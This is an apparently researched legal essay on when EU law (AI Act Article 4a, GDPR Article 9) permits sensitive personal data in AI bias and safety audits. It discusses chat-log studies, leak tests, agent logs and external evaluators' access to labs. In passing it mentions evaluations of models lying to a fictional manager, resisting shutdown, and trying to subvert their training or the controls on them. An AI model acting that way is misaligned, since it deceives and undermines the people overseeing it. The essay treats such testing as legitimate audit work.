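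The draft guidelines are about training, so auditors can use this argument only by analogy. The argument would be most persuasive for a general benchmark whose compiler has tried to filter out sensitive posts. It would not help an auditor who collects posts about eating disorders to test how a model replies to them, because that auditor is looking for health data.

### Logs of real users' conversations

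Logs show how people actually write to a chatbot and how it responds, but they are the material most likely to contain sensitive data. Two OpenAI projects used logs in different ways.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had stored it. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers had written between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. OpenAI removed personal identifiers before the researchers had access to the prompts. The researchers had the models answer the prompts again for invented users whose first names suggested a gender and a race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White).

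A language model compared the replies, so fewer people had to read private chats. For each pair, it judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not show it which name had produced which reply. They then subtracted the share of pairs that went against the stereotype from the share that matched it.

The subtraction matters because replies vary by chance. One prompt was a request for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot uses each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of the pairs will suggest education projects for the woman and engineering projects for the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. Subtracting one share from the other gives zero, which is correct because the name had no effect.

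Across random prompts, Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs and no significant difference in the quality of replies. The rate was above 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The automated ratings agreed closely with human ratings for gender but less closely for race, so the results for race are less reliable.

The researchers did not need to know any user's ethnicity. They removed the few prompts that mentioned the user's name or revealed the user's gender or race, because these would have interfered with the test. So the invented names raise no issue under Article 9, but the prompts might. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their faith and their marriages, and some of the 1.1 million prompts almost certainly mention such things. A CV may still identify its author through the employers and schools it lists, even with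 the name deleted.

If the prompts came from people protected by the GDPR and could reasonably be traced to them after the clean-up, the set would be a mixed dataset like the one in the Meta case, and Article 9 would cover all of it. Even a perfect clean-up solves only part of the problem, because altering or erasing personal data is also processing under the GDPR. The program that removes the names has to process the original conversations, including the sensitive ones. Using a language model for this limits how many people see the data, but the GDPR applies to automated processing too.

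OpenAI's second project looked for sensitive information on purpose. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
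| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. The user figure amounts to 1,500 people in every million weekly users. OpenAI based its estimates on real traffic, and it presumably had to link messages to accounts to count users. A label that marks an account as possibly suicidal is health data about its owner. Emotional attachment is harder to classify because it is not an illness, but a conversation that shows it may also reveal a person's mental state.

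OpenAI warns that such rare events are difficult to measure and that it has to accept some false alarms from its system. If, for example, one user in 10,000 is in crisis and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, then among a million users it will flag at most 100 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Under the CJEU's case law, Article 9 also protects the people wrongly flagged, because a false statement about someone's mental health is still health data. An auditor therefore cannot argue that a detector is too inaccurate to produce sensitive data.

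OpenAI also tested its models outside live traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the new mental health tests were built around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal replies. This description doesn't show how much of the text came from users. If staff see a failure in the logs and write a new conversation that poses the same difficulty, the test contains no sensitive data, although finding the failure involved such data. If they copy the original conversation, the test probably does contain sensitive data. If they paraphrase it, the answer depends on whether anyone could still recognise the person.

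### Sensitive text extracted in a leak test

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word. In a leak test, auditors try to trigger this, for example by giving the model the beginning of a document and checking whether it supplies the rest. The reply may contain someone's medical history even if the prompt contains no sensitive data.

The EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone can identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their data by querying it, according to the summary in Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*. A leak test can therefore help show whether the model itself contains personal data. But Velli (2024) notes that the opinion does not cover sensitive data, so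 auditors must themselves apply the CJEU's judgments to the test results.

An auditor who saves a reply that describes a real, identifiable woman as having HIV is storing sensitive data, even if the auditor was looking for any memorised text and not for medical facts. This is true whether the diagnosis came from the training data or the model made it up. If the model made up the woman too, there is no personal data. Auditors often cannot tell these cases apart without searching the training data or the web for the person, which means using her data again.

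The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping treat measures against memorisation as a way to reduce the risks to people's rights, but testing whether those measures work may itself require an exception from the ban on processing sensitive data. A provider can avoid part of this problem by placing invented records in the training data and checking whether the model repeats them. This measures the model's tendency to memorise without exposing anyone's data, though it cannot show which real records have leaked. An external evaluator who receives the finished model cannot use this method, because the records have to be added before training.

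### Participants in human experiments

Some audits observe people while they use a model. The researchers usually know who the participants are, so they are handling personal data. Whether the data are sensitive depends on what the researchers record. In a human uplift study, they may need only the participants' education and test scores. If they ask about depression before and after a month of chatbot use, they are collecting health data.

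Studies of manipulation often involve political opinions. For example, researchers testing whether a model can change people's views on immigration ask participants for their views before and after they talk to it. The answers are sensitive data as long as someone can link them to the participants, even though the study tests the model's ability to persuade and does not compare groups.

People who only help to evaluate a model can also be a source of sensitive data. Eloundou and colleagues avoided using their users' ethnicity, but they recruited human raters to check their automated ratings and balanced the group by racial identity for the ratings about race. By contrast, the clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI gave professional judgements, which need not reveal anything sensitive about the clinicians. Researchers can ask participants and raters for explicit consent, which is much harder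 to obtain from the people in a million old chat logs.

### Tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and deception

Like questions about pathogens, tests for hacking and deception rarely involve sensitive data. In a typical hacking test, the model attacks a computer that the testers set up. A deception test may place the model in a fictional company and check whether it lies to a fictional manager. Neither test concerns a real person, and the auditors can document that in a few lines.

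The position can change when testers let the model act as an agent, carrying out tasks itself by browsing the web, running programs or sending messages. Testers normally log everything the agent does and retrieves. If the agent looks up an engineer during a hacking test and opens a page about her trade union work, the log now contains sensitive data about her. If the test network contains a copy of a real hospital database, the agent may open hundreds of patient files, and the log will keep whatever was displayed. The patients have never used the model and do not know the test took place. Under the Meta judgment, it makes no difference that the testers had no interest in them.

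Testers can prevent much of this by filling the test network with invented records, blocking access to the internet, and logging the agent's commands but not the contents of the files it opens. But sometimes they need those contents to understand what the agent did, and sometimes an agent reaches a system they did not intend it to reach. In either case, they should treat the whole log as sensitive until they have separated out the strangers' records. The EDPB's reasoning about incidental collection may help testers who took precautions, but no authority appears to have applied it to an agent's logs.

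Searching for misuse after release also brings sensitive data into these audits. A provider that wants to know whether anyone has used its model to plan an attack has to search real conversations, including what users say in them about their illnesses and beliefs. A detector for violent extremism can create more sensitive data by labelling accounts with the political or religious views it infers. A weapons question that involves no sensitive data when a tester writes it may therefore come with a lot of it when an auditor finds the same question in a user's chat history.

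## Deciding whether a safety failure counts as a bias

Article 4a covers only the detection and correction of biases, and neither the AI Act nor its recitals explain what a bias is.

One of the two chatbots described earlier misses 8% of suicidal crises when users mention being gay and 2% otherwise, while the other misses 5% for everybody. On a broad reading, a bias is any systematic error likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, so both chatbots may be biased. On a narrow reading, a model is biased only if it treats some people differently from others or serves them worse. The second chatbot is then dangerous but not biased, and Article 4a's permission does not cover its audit.

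No court or data protection authority appears to have chosen between the two readings.

### Arguments for the broad reading

People do not use the word "bias" only for the treatment of groups. Van Bekkum quotes dictionary definitions that range from an unfair personal opinion to a simple preference for one subject over another. He then describes three situations that a developer might come across:

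- a calculation error, such as the software fault that made it necessary to correct an election result in the German state of Saxony;
- a training dataset in which men outnumber women;
- a dating app with few users from some ethnic groups, whose members may then become even less visible in the app.

He concludes that all three could be biases under Article 10(2). The fault in Saxony had nothing to do with the voters' ethnicity or religion. If such an error can be a bias, so can a chatbot's tendency to miss calls for help. Van Bekkum points out that Article 10(2)(f) refers to health, safety and fundamental rights as well as discrimination, which could make its scope much broader. Article 4a(2) repeats that list of harms.

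Statisticians also use the term without comparing groups. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards organisations, defines statistical bias as a consistent gap between an estimate and the true value. If a model rates every user's risk of suicide two points too low on a ten-point scale, its estimates are statistically biased even though it treats everyone alike. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) observes that psychologists use the word to mean a departure from rational judgement, and that the Act does not specify which of these meanings applies. Article 14 of the Act uses the word in a sense unrelated to groups when it warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

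In the 2021 impact assessment for its original proposal, the European Commission defined biases as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes" (quoted in Meding). The Commission gave favouring one group of users over others as an example, which implies that there can be other kinds. Meding also thinks the legislators had a fairly technical idea of bias in mind, concerned with the diversity of the training data. A dataset with very few indirect or ironic references to suicide lacks diversity in this sense, whoever wrote them.

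The purpose of the permission also supports the broader reading. The words "including discrimination" in recital 9 show that the European Parliament and Council of the EU had other harmful effects in mind too. An error that affects everybody can do more damage than one that affects a minority. If one in twenty users in crisis is gay, the chatbot with unequal failure rates misses 2.3% of all crises, while the chatbot with equal failure rates misses 5%. Under the narrow reading, only the auditors of the less dangerous chatbot can use the permission.

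Under the narrow reading, the permission would also, oddly, cover a more intrusive audit but not a less intrusive one. Comparing gay users with others requires auditors to read conversations about suicide and record who is gay, whereas measuring the overall failure rate requires only the conversations.

### Arguments for the narrow reading

The grammar of Article 4a favours the narrow reading. The permission covers "biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons". The words after "biases" limit which biases qualify, so a failure that endangers health must still be a bias to be covered, just as a rule about "dogs that are likely to bite" applies to some dogs and not to every animal that bites. The EDPB and EDPS likewise wrote in paragraph 13 of their joint opinion that the scope of Article 4a(2) should be limited to biases likely to have one of the three effects.

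Other provisions of the Act use separate words, "errors" and "risks", for faults in general. Article 10(3) requires the datasets of high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible, while Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine the same datasets for biases. If every harmful systematic error were a bias, these two duties would largely overlap. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify all kinds of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it contains no permission to use sensitive data.

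The European standards bodies divide the work similarly. One draft standard, described in iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, sets out a process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Another, summarised in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), deals only with bias. This division fits the Act's own structure, but it is weak evidence because standards writers may split a subject for convenience.

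The reason for lifting the ban also suggests that bias involves a comparison between groups. Deman explains that Article 10(5) rested on the idea that biases against certain groups cannot be found and corrected using only non-sensitive data. In a general audit of crisis responses, however, the sensitive data are the content of the conversations, not a label for sorting people. The auditors may need that content just as much, but the legislator set out to solve a different problem.

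Two official texts describe the permission in terms of discrimination or protected attributes. According to Recital 70 of the 2024 Act, the permission is meant to protect people from "the discrimination that might result from the bias in AI systems". Van Bekkum relied on this recital to conclude that the dataset with too many men fits Article 10(5) best of his three situations. In paragraph 14 of their opinion, the EDPB and EDPS asked the legislator for examples of systems and models that could "adversely affect individuals based on protected characteristics".

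Neither text is conclusive. Recital 70 explains the old permission, not the new one, and the joint opinion concerned a draft that the legislator later rewrote. But the only example in recital 9, tools for assessing permit applications, also concerns "certain groups". None of the official explanations of the permission mentions a failure that affects everybody equally.

### What the technical definitions add

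The ISO/IEC report defines bias in general as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others, and treats statistical bias as a separate term. Its example of a university that rejects every applicant closely resembles the second chatbot. The university's policy is unbiased because it makes no distinctions, although qualified applicants would consider it unfair. A chatbot that misses the same share of crises in every group would be unbiased in the same sense. The definition has some standing in Europe because CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition of the report, though technical reports are not binding.

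The definition only partly supports the narrow reading, because it covers differences in the treatment of objects as well as people. ISO/IEC's examples include an image-recognition system in a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. Suppose a chatbot recognises open statements of suicidal intent but overlooks hints. It treats two kinds of message differently, which is a bias under ISO/IEC's definition even if users of every background hint equally often. The technical definition therefore requires a comparison, but not necessarily one between people. To argue that the comparison must be between people, supporters of the narrow reading have to rely on the recitals and on the purpose of the permission.

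The new draft European standard may not help much. According to DIN, the German standards institute, it covers bias that is unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification of the AI system", whether the bias comes from the data or the algorithm's design. This may work well for engineers, who need to know which behaviour to correct. But it would be circular as a test for using sensitive data, because a company could widen its own permission by writing a longer specification. Meding notes that standards committees have considerable discretion but must stay within the law. A standard therefore cannot extend an exception to the GDPR, although it can show what engineers mean by bias.

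### Why the narrow reading is more likely to prevail

The most serious objection to the narrow reading, under which a bias is always a difference between people, is that Article 4a mentions health and safety separately from discrimination. The narrow reading seems to make those words pointless.

The words "health and safety" have a function under the narrow reading too, because a model can endanger one group's health without breaking equality law, as the chatbot that fails gay users does. Or suppose a model recommends a dose of a common medicine that is safe for most people but dangerous for carriers of a certain gene variant. The model serves the carriers worse, and the result may be fatal, but none of the equality directives covers genetic features. Without the words "health and safety", auditors who wanted to use genetic data to investigate the dosing error would have to argue that it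 harms a fundamental right.

The broad reading has a similar difficulty with the word "biases". If the legislator had meant any systematic error, it could have written "errors", as it did in Article 10(3).

Exceptions to the ban on using sensitive data must be narrow, and this rule probably decides the matter. When two readings are possible, a court should prefer the one that lifts the ban less often, though it cannot ignore part of the text. The broad reading would lift the ban very often, because almost every safety test looks for systematic errors that could harm somebody. Civil society groups already consider the permission too wide. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, warns that Article 4a could make the use of sensitive data in AI "more normal, rather than exceptional". It adds that authorities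 will find misuse harder to detect in systems outside the high-risk class, to which most of the Act's requirements do not apply.

The argument that general failures can hurt more people is a good one, mainly for changing the law. A provider that relies on the broad reading and turns out to be wrong has used sensitive data without an exception, and faces fines for breaching Article 9 of the GDPR. Auditors should therefore plan as if the narrow reading is correct.

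A difference can count as a bias even if the equality directives do not protect the groups being compared. The legislator did not adopt the joint opinion's phrase "protected characteristics". Recital 9 refers to "certain groups", and Article 4a(2) does not restrict which groups an audit may compare. Differences by political opinion, trade union membership or genetic make-up can therefore qualify if they are likely to cause one of the three harms.

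The same applies to combinations of attributes. A model may give good advice to women and to older people overall, but poor advice to older women from one religious minority. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination, and Meding reports that it is still unclear how far EU courts recognise it as a distinct form of discrimination. An auditor who can show a likely danger to these women's health does not need that question to be settled.

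### What counts as a group

Under ISO/IEC's definition, the members of a group must have shared characteristics, and being affected by the same error is not enough. Being gay is a characteristic that people have before they write to the chatbot, whereas belonging to the 5% whose crises the chatbot misses only describes the error. If that counted as a shared characteristic, any error would be a bias against the people it affects, and the narrow reading would mean the same as the broad one.

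An auditor might argue instead that suicidal users are a group because they share a state of health. This works when the group can be compared with other users. If a chatbot gives worse tax advice to users who have mentioned depression, for example, auditors can compare its answers to them with its answers to other users who asked the same questions. But a test of whether the chatbot notices suicidal crises has no such comparison, because other users have no crisis to notice. Direct discrimination in EU equality law likewise requires a comparison with somebody "in a comparable situation".

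Auditors may also identify the relevant characteristic only after the audit has begun. They might first notice that a chatbot tends to miss messages that refer to fate or divine punishment, and then suspect that it serves religious users worse. Once they suspect this, they are investigating a possible bias even on the narrow reading. They do not have to prove the difference in advance, but they need a reason to suspect one. Otherwise, every unexplained error would count as a possible bias against some unidentified group.

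### Eight audits under both readings

The table covers only whether each failure is a bias, on the assumption that each is likely to cause one of the three harms in Article 4a(2).

| Audit | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis responses compared across religious or ethnic groups | Bias: the model may overlook more crises in one group | Bias: repeated errors endanger health |
| Crisis responses measured for all users together | Not a bias: the audit compares no groups | Bias, if the errors follow a pattern |
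| Medical advice compared by disability | Bias, if the advice is less accurate for disabled people | Bias: wrong advice endangers health |
| Resistance to misuse compared across languages | Bias, if speakers of some languages have weaker protection; doubtful if the misuse threatens everybody | Bias: the safeguards fail in a predictable way |
| Misuse filters that flag one religion's users more often | Bias: one group suffers more false alarms | Bias: repeated false alarms restrict people's rights |
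| Leaks of memorised health records | Not a bias, unless the audit compares whose records leak | Bias: a repeatable fault exposes private data |
| Persuasion experiments that record political opinions | Not a bias, unless the audit compares how the model treats people with different opinions | Doubtful: persuasiveness is an ability and not an error |
| Tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control | Not a bias: the danger does not depend on a difference between groups | Weapons knowledge: no, because it is an ability. Resistance to shutdown: perhaps, as a systematic fault |

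The broad reading also has limits, because it covers only systematic errors. It would include a chatbot that regularly misses indirect messages about a crisis, but not one that misses 5% of crises at random. Auditors often cannot tell whether errors are systematic until they have looked for a pattern, so on the broad reading the permission would in practice cover that search too.

The broad reading is less useful for the gravest frontier risks, such as weapons knowledge. A model that correctly explains how to make a nerve agent has made no factual mistake. Its provider may call the answer a failure of the safeguards, but the knowledge itself is a capability. This limit seldom matters because most tests for weapons knowledge involve no sensitive data.

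Good medical advice should often differ depending on a patient's disability. A patient with kidney disease, for example, may need a lower dose than other patients. ISO/IEC similarly notes that employers generally should not consider age when hiring, but that age can be essential in choosing a treatment. A difference in advice is therefore not enough to show bias, and auditors have to ask whether the advice is wrong more often for disabled people. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people. ISO/IEC gives the example of voice assistants that fail to recognise people with speech impairments.

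Whether a safety failure counts as a bias depends partly on which measure the auditor uses. Deman describes two that researchers often use. Statistical parity requires a model to give a positive result, such as a recommendation for treatment, at the same rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the rates of correct positive results and of false alarms to be the same in every group. An auditor who applied statistical parity to medical advice would treat medically justified differences as bias, whereas equalised odds takes into account who needs the treatment.

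Audits of crisis responses and misuse filters can both find violations of equalised odds. The chatbot that fails gay users recognises 98% of crises among most users but 92% among gay users, so its true positive rates differ. A misuse filter might flag one in 1,000 innocent users generally but five in 1,000 innocent users who write about Islam, so its false positive rates differ. These false alarms may lead to blocked accounts and employees reading private messages. The safety measure itself then harms rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of religion.

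Audits across languages are harder to classify. If a model refuses to write fraudulent messages in English but writes them readily in Hungarian, the danger falls unequally on people in Hungary. If it reveals how to make a weapon only when asked in Hungarian, everybody is in danger. The narrow reading covers the fraud case more clearly than the weapons case. Auditors will rarely have to decide whether such failures count as bias, because they can test for them by translating the same requests into many languages, and language is not in itself sensitive data.

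A leak test can become a bias audit if the auditors intend a real comparison between groups. For instance, they might suspect that a model repeats the records of patients with rare diseases more often than those of other patients, perhaps because the training data contains fewer similar records. A persuasion experiment that measures how far a model can shift people's views on immigration tests an ability. It can likewise become a bias audit if the auditors look for a difference in treatment, such as whether the model argues more honestly with supporters of one party than with supporters of another. In both cases, the auditors may use the same records as in a general safety audit to answer a different question.

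### When a safety audit adds a group comparison

This gives providers an obvious way to get around the narrow reading. Suppose a company wants to read 100,000 conversations about suicide to find out how often its chatbot fails. Its lawyers explain that Article 4a does not cover a general safety audit, so the team adds a comparison of Christian, Muslim and non-religious users and renames the project a bias audit.

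Renaming the project does not bring all of it within the permission. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle (Article 5(1)(b)), organisations must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The principle also binds anyone who relies on Article 4a. A project may have two purposes, but each needs its own lawful basis and, where the data are sensitive, its own exception to the ban. Article 4a can cover comparing religious groups, but measuring failures in general needs another exception.

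To separate the two, the team can ask what data it would need for the comparison alone. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would need roughly 200 crisis conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 8%, at the usual 5% significance level. With three groups, that makes about 600 conversations. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% would require about 3,800 per group, or 11,400 in all. Even the larger sample does not justify reading 100,000 conversations. A company could inflate the number by claiming an interest in smaller differences, but it would then have to explain why such small differences are likely to harm anybody.

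The comparison may also require less information about each conversation. To check whether the chatbot recognised a crisis, auditors may need the message and the reply, but not the user's whole history. If they keep the history so that colleagues can study how crises develop, they are keeping it for the general audit.

Article 4a's conditions on re-use, deletion and record-keeping make a pretext harder to maintain. The company should not be able to reuse the conversations as a general test set, or keep them after correcting the bias. A data protection authority can also compare the company's recorded reasons for using sensitive data with the original project plan. If the comparison of religious groups first appeared after the lawyers objected, and nobody can give a reason to suspect a difference, the authority will probably conclude that the real purpose was something else.

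A mixed audit can include an honest comparison between groups even if the provider also cares about its overall failure rate. A provider might run a persona test and find that the chatbot responds less helpfully to invented users who mention praying, or it might receive complaints from a religious community. It then has a reason to compare real users, and it can decide in advance which groups to compare, how many conversations to read, and how large a difference would lead it to change the model.

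Once the team running such an audit knows how often the chatbot fails in each group and how large the groups are, it can calculate the overall failure rate without looking at another conversation. If the figures are anonymous, the GDPR does not prevent the team from using them in a safety report. But going back to the conversations to study failures unrelated to religion is a new use of sensitive data, and Article 4a does not cover it.

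Corrections can also benefit other users. Suppose the team discovers that the chatbot overlooks crises among religious users because it treats phrases about wanting to be with God only as expressions of faith. Article 4a covers the correction of a bias, so the team may use the data to fix this to the extent strictly necessary. The correction remains lawful even if the model also becomes better at recognising indirect messages from non-religious users. But if the team wants to keep the conversations afterwards to train a general crisis detector, it needs another exception or test material that contains no real person's data.

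## Who may rely on the permission, and at what stage

Even when an audit does look for bias, Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, not every organisation that might run the audit. The Act's wider term, "operator", also includes importers, distributors and the EU representatives of foreign providers, but Article 4a does not use it. Van Bekkum saw the similar limit in the old rule as a way to restrict how many organisations store sensitive data.

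### Providers and deployers

The developer of a frontier model becomes its provider by placing it on the EU market, and may then rely on paragraph 2. Paragraph 2 is also available to a company that turns the model into a customer-service chatbot and sells it under its own name, and to a bank that uses the chatbot.

The distinction between provider and deployer therefore matters less than it did. Van Bekkum gives the example of an insurance company that buys an AI system and fine-tunes it on its own data. Under the old rule, the insurer could use sensitive data only if fine-tuning made it a provider, and it was unclear whether it did. Article 4a covers the insurer whether or not it is a provider.

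But providers and deployers may not pool their data. Suppose the bank knows which of its customers have registered a disability and suspects that the chatbot serves them worse. The model's developer could investigate the cause. Both companies may rely on Article 4a, but condition (d), which keeps sensitive data from other parties, stops the bank from sending the developer its list of disabled customers. Van Bekkum criticised the old rule for this restriction, because a developer often cannot understand a bias without knowing how its customers use the system. The bank can still report, for example, that the chatbot gave wrong answers to 9% of disabled customers and 4% of others, and the developer can then try to reproduce the difference with invented customers.

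### Evaluators, universities and public authorities

| Organisation | Can it rely on Article 4a in its own right? |
|---|---|
| Developer of a frontier model | Yes, as provider, at least once the model is on the EU market |
| Company that builds a product on the model | Yes, as provider or deployer of its own system |
| Hired testing firm | No; at most, it can handle the data on behalf of a provider or deployer |
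| Independent evaluator | No |
| University | Not for testing other organisations' models; yes for AI systems it uses in its own work |
| Government AI security institute | Not for testing other organisations' models |
| The Commission's AI Office | Not for evaluations under Article 92 |

An organisation that only tests models has a weak case for relying on the permission as a deployer. A testing firm that sends 10,000 prompts to a chatbot does use an AI system under its own authority, which fits the words of the definition but not the reason for extending the permission. Recital 9 includes deployers because their actions can result in harmful biases, whereas a tester's prompts are not used to make decisions about any customer, patient or job applicant. The definition also mentions only systems, so it would not help an evaluator who has access to a bare model. Since exceptions to the ban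 must be narrow, evaluators should not base an audit on deployer status.

A university that tests a company's model is in the same position, although it is a deployer of any chatbot it offers its students. If it builds a model solely for scientific research, Article 2(6) excludes that model from the AI Act, so the permission does not apply. Universities will more often need the GDPR's research exception.

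Government institutes have tested frontier models for several years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US and UK institutes had worked on its o3 model, and that outside assessors received early versions and release candidates. Article 4a has no category for public authorities, so an institute does not qualify by being a public body. An institute in an EU country would need a different legal ground for using sensitive data.

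Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models to investigate systemic risks at EU level, or to assess compliance when the information it has obtained from a provider is not enough. It can request access to the model, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A separate regulation governs how EU institutions use personal data, with a ban on processing sensitive data and exceptions much like those in the GDPR. Recital 9 links Article 4a to that regulation too, but this helps an EU institution only when it is a provider or deployer, for instance when it screens job applicants with AI. It does not help the Commission in an Article 92 evaluation, because the Commission is not acting as a provider or deployer.

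It can be argued that Articles 92 and 78 together lift the ban for the AI Office. Article 92 grants access to models but does not mention sensitive data. Article 78 requires the authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing the risk, to protect them, and to delete them when no longer needed. This is a weaker basis than Article 4a, because neither article obliges the AI Office to try synthetic data first. The Commission has to adopt detailed rules for evaluations under Article 92 and could settle the question there, though it does not arise when evaluators test a model with invented users.

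### Whether a processor is an "other party"

A provider may want to hire a testing firm for a bias audit. Condition (d) requires that the sensitive data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The words "otherwise accessed" are broad enough to cover someone who reads a record on the provider's screen, even if no copy leaves the building. But the Act does not define "other parties".

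Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, under a contract and on documented instructions. A processor needs no exception of its own, because it works under the controller's. The definition of "third party" in Article 4(10) of the GDPR excludes processors and people who work under the direct authority of the controller or processor. If "other party" means the same as "third party", a provider can give sensitive data to a testing firm it hires as a processor.

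There are good reasons to think it does not mean the same. In ordinary language, a separate company is another party, whatever its contract provides. The legislator knew the term "third party" and used it elsewhere in the AI Act, for example in the rules on real-world testing. Exceptions to the ban must also be narrow, and every additional organisation that holds the data is another place from which it could be stolen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

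On the other hand, a cloud company that stores data for a provider is normally a processor too. If processors counted as other parties, a provider could not keep the data on rented servers, and the permission would be useless to most small companies. Condition (c) restricts access to "authorised persons" with a duty of confidentiality, a wider group than employees. Because the six conditions supplement the GDPR, it is also natural to interpret them in its terms.

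*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reflects the same uncertainty in its compliance questions for providers, which are based on the old rule. One question is whether outside firms that help with testing or bias correction meet equivalent security standards, which assumes they may take part. Another is whether the provider has verified that its cloud storage and testing environments allow no external access to sensitive data. A provider could answer yes to both if the outside firm worked only inside an environment the provider controlled.

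No court or data protection authority appears to have decided whether processors are other parties. They probably are not, mainly because treating them as other parties would rule out ordinary cloud storage. But a provider can do without a testing firm more easily than a cloud host. A provider that gives a testing firm access should be able to explain why its own staff could not do the work, and should keep the data on its own systems.

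The answer affects hired firms much more than independent evaluators:

| | If processors are other parties | If processors are not other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Hired firm that follows the provider's instructions | May design the test but not see the data | May see the data under a processor contract |
| Evaluator that chooses its own questions and methods | May not see the data | May not see the data |

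An evaluator that decides what to investigate, and how, is a controller under the GDPR, even if its contract calls it a processor. Sharing those decisions with the provider as joint controllers would not be enough, because the evaluator would still need its own exception to the ban, and Article 4a does not give it one. The independence that makes an external audit credible therefore prevents the auditor from using the data under Article 4a.

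### The access arrangements of autumn 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, says their access to internal tools is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data.

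Employee-like access does not make METR's staff employees under data protection law. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Evaluators who ask their own questions and publish their own conclusions do not work under Anthropic's direct authority, so they probably count as "other parties" under condition (d), whether or not processors do. The right to redact customer data protects people from a report's readers, but it does not solve this problem, because condition (d) concerns access and the evaluators have already had access by the time they write the report.

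This matters only if the team can reach sensitive data. METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, a question that can be answered without users' medical histories. If the internal tools also let METR's staff search user conversations, Anthropic should block that function or rely on another exception. Article 4a would be of little use even without condition (d), because most questions about dangerous capabilities or loss of control do not concern a bias.

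OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, sets out more detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They work on site, on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, may use some of its own tools, and has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.

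Transluce is more likely to be a controller than a processor. A processor works on its client's behalf, whereas Transluce assesses OpenAI for the public and gives the full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although OpenAI's control over equipment and access makes Transluce look a little like a processor. Its status could matter in practice because its staff may read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. A transcript in which a model lies to a fictional manager is harmless, but one built from a real user's conversation about an illness may contain health data, so OpenAI should filter out transcripts of the second kind before the assessors read them.

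In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The criticism is fair if the aim is to understand the company's models and practices. But narrower access is an advantage for data protection, because OpenAI needs no exception to the ban for records that the assessors cannot open.

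### Auditing without handing over data

An evaluator can test a chatbot on a provider's real conversations without receiving them. It writes a program that sorts conversations by group and counts the failures, tests it on invented records, and gives it to the provider. The provider, relying on Article 4a, runs the program on real conversations inside its own systems and returns only the totals. The evaluator might learn, for example, that the chatbot missed 12 crises in 600 conversations with non-religious users and 48 in 600 with religious users.

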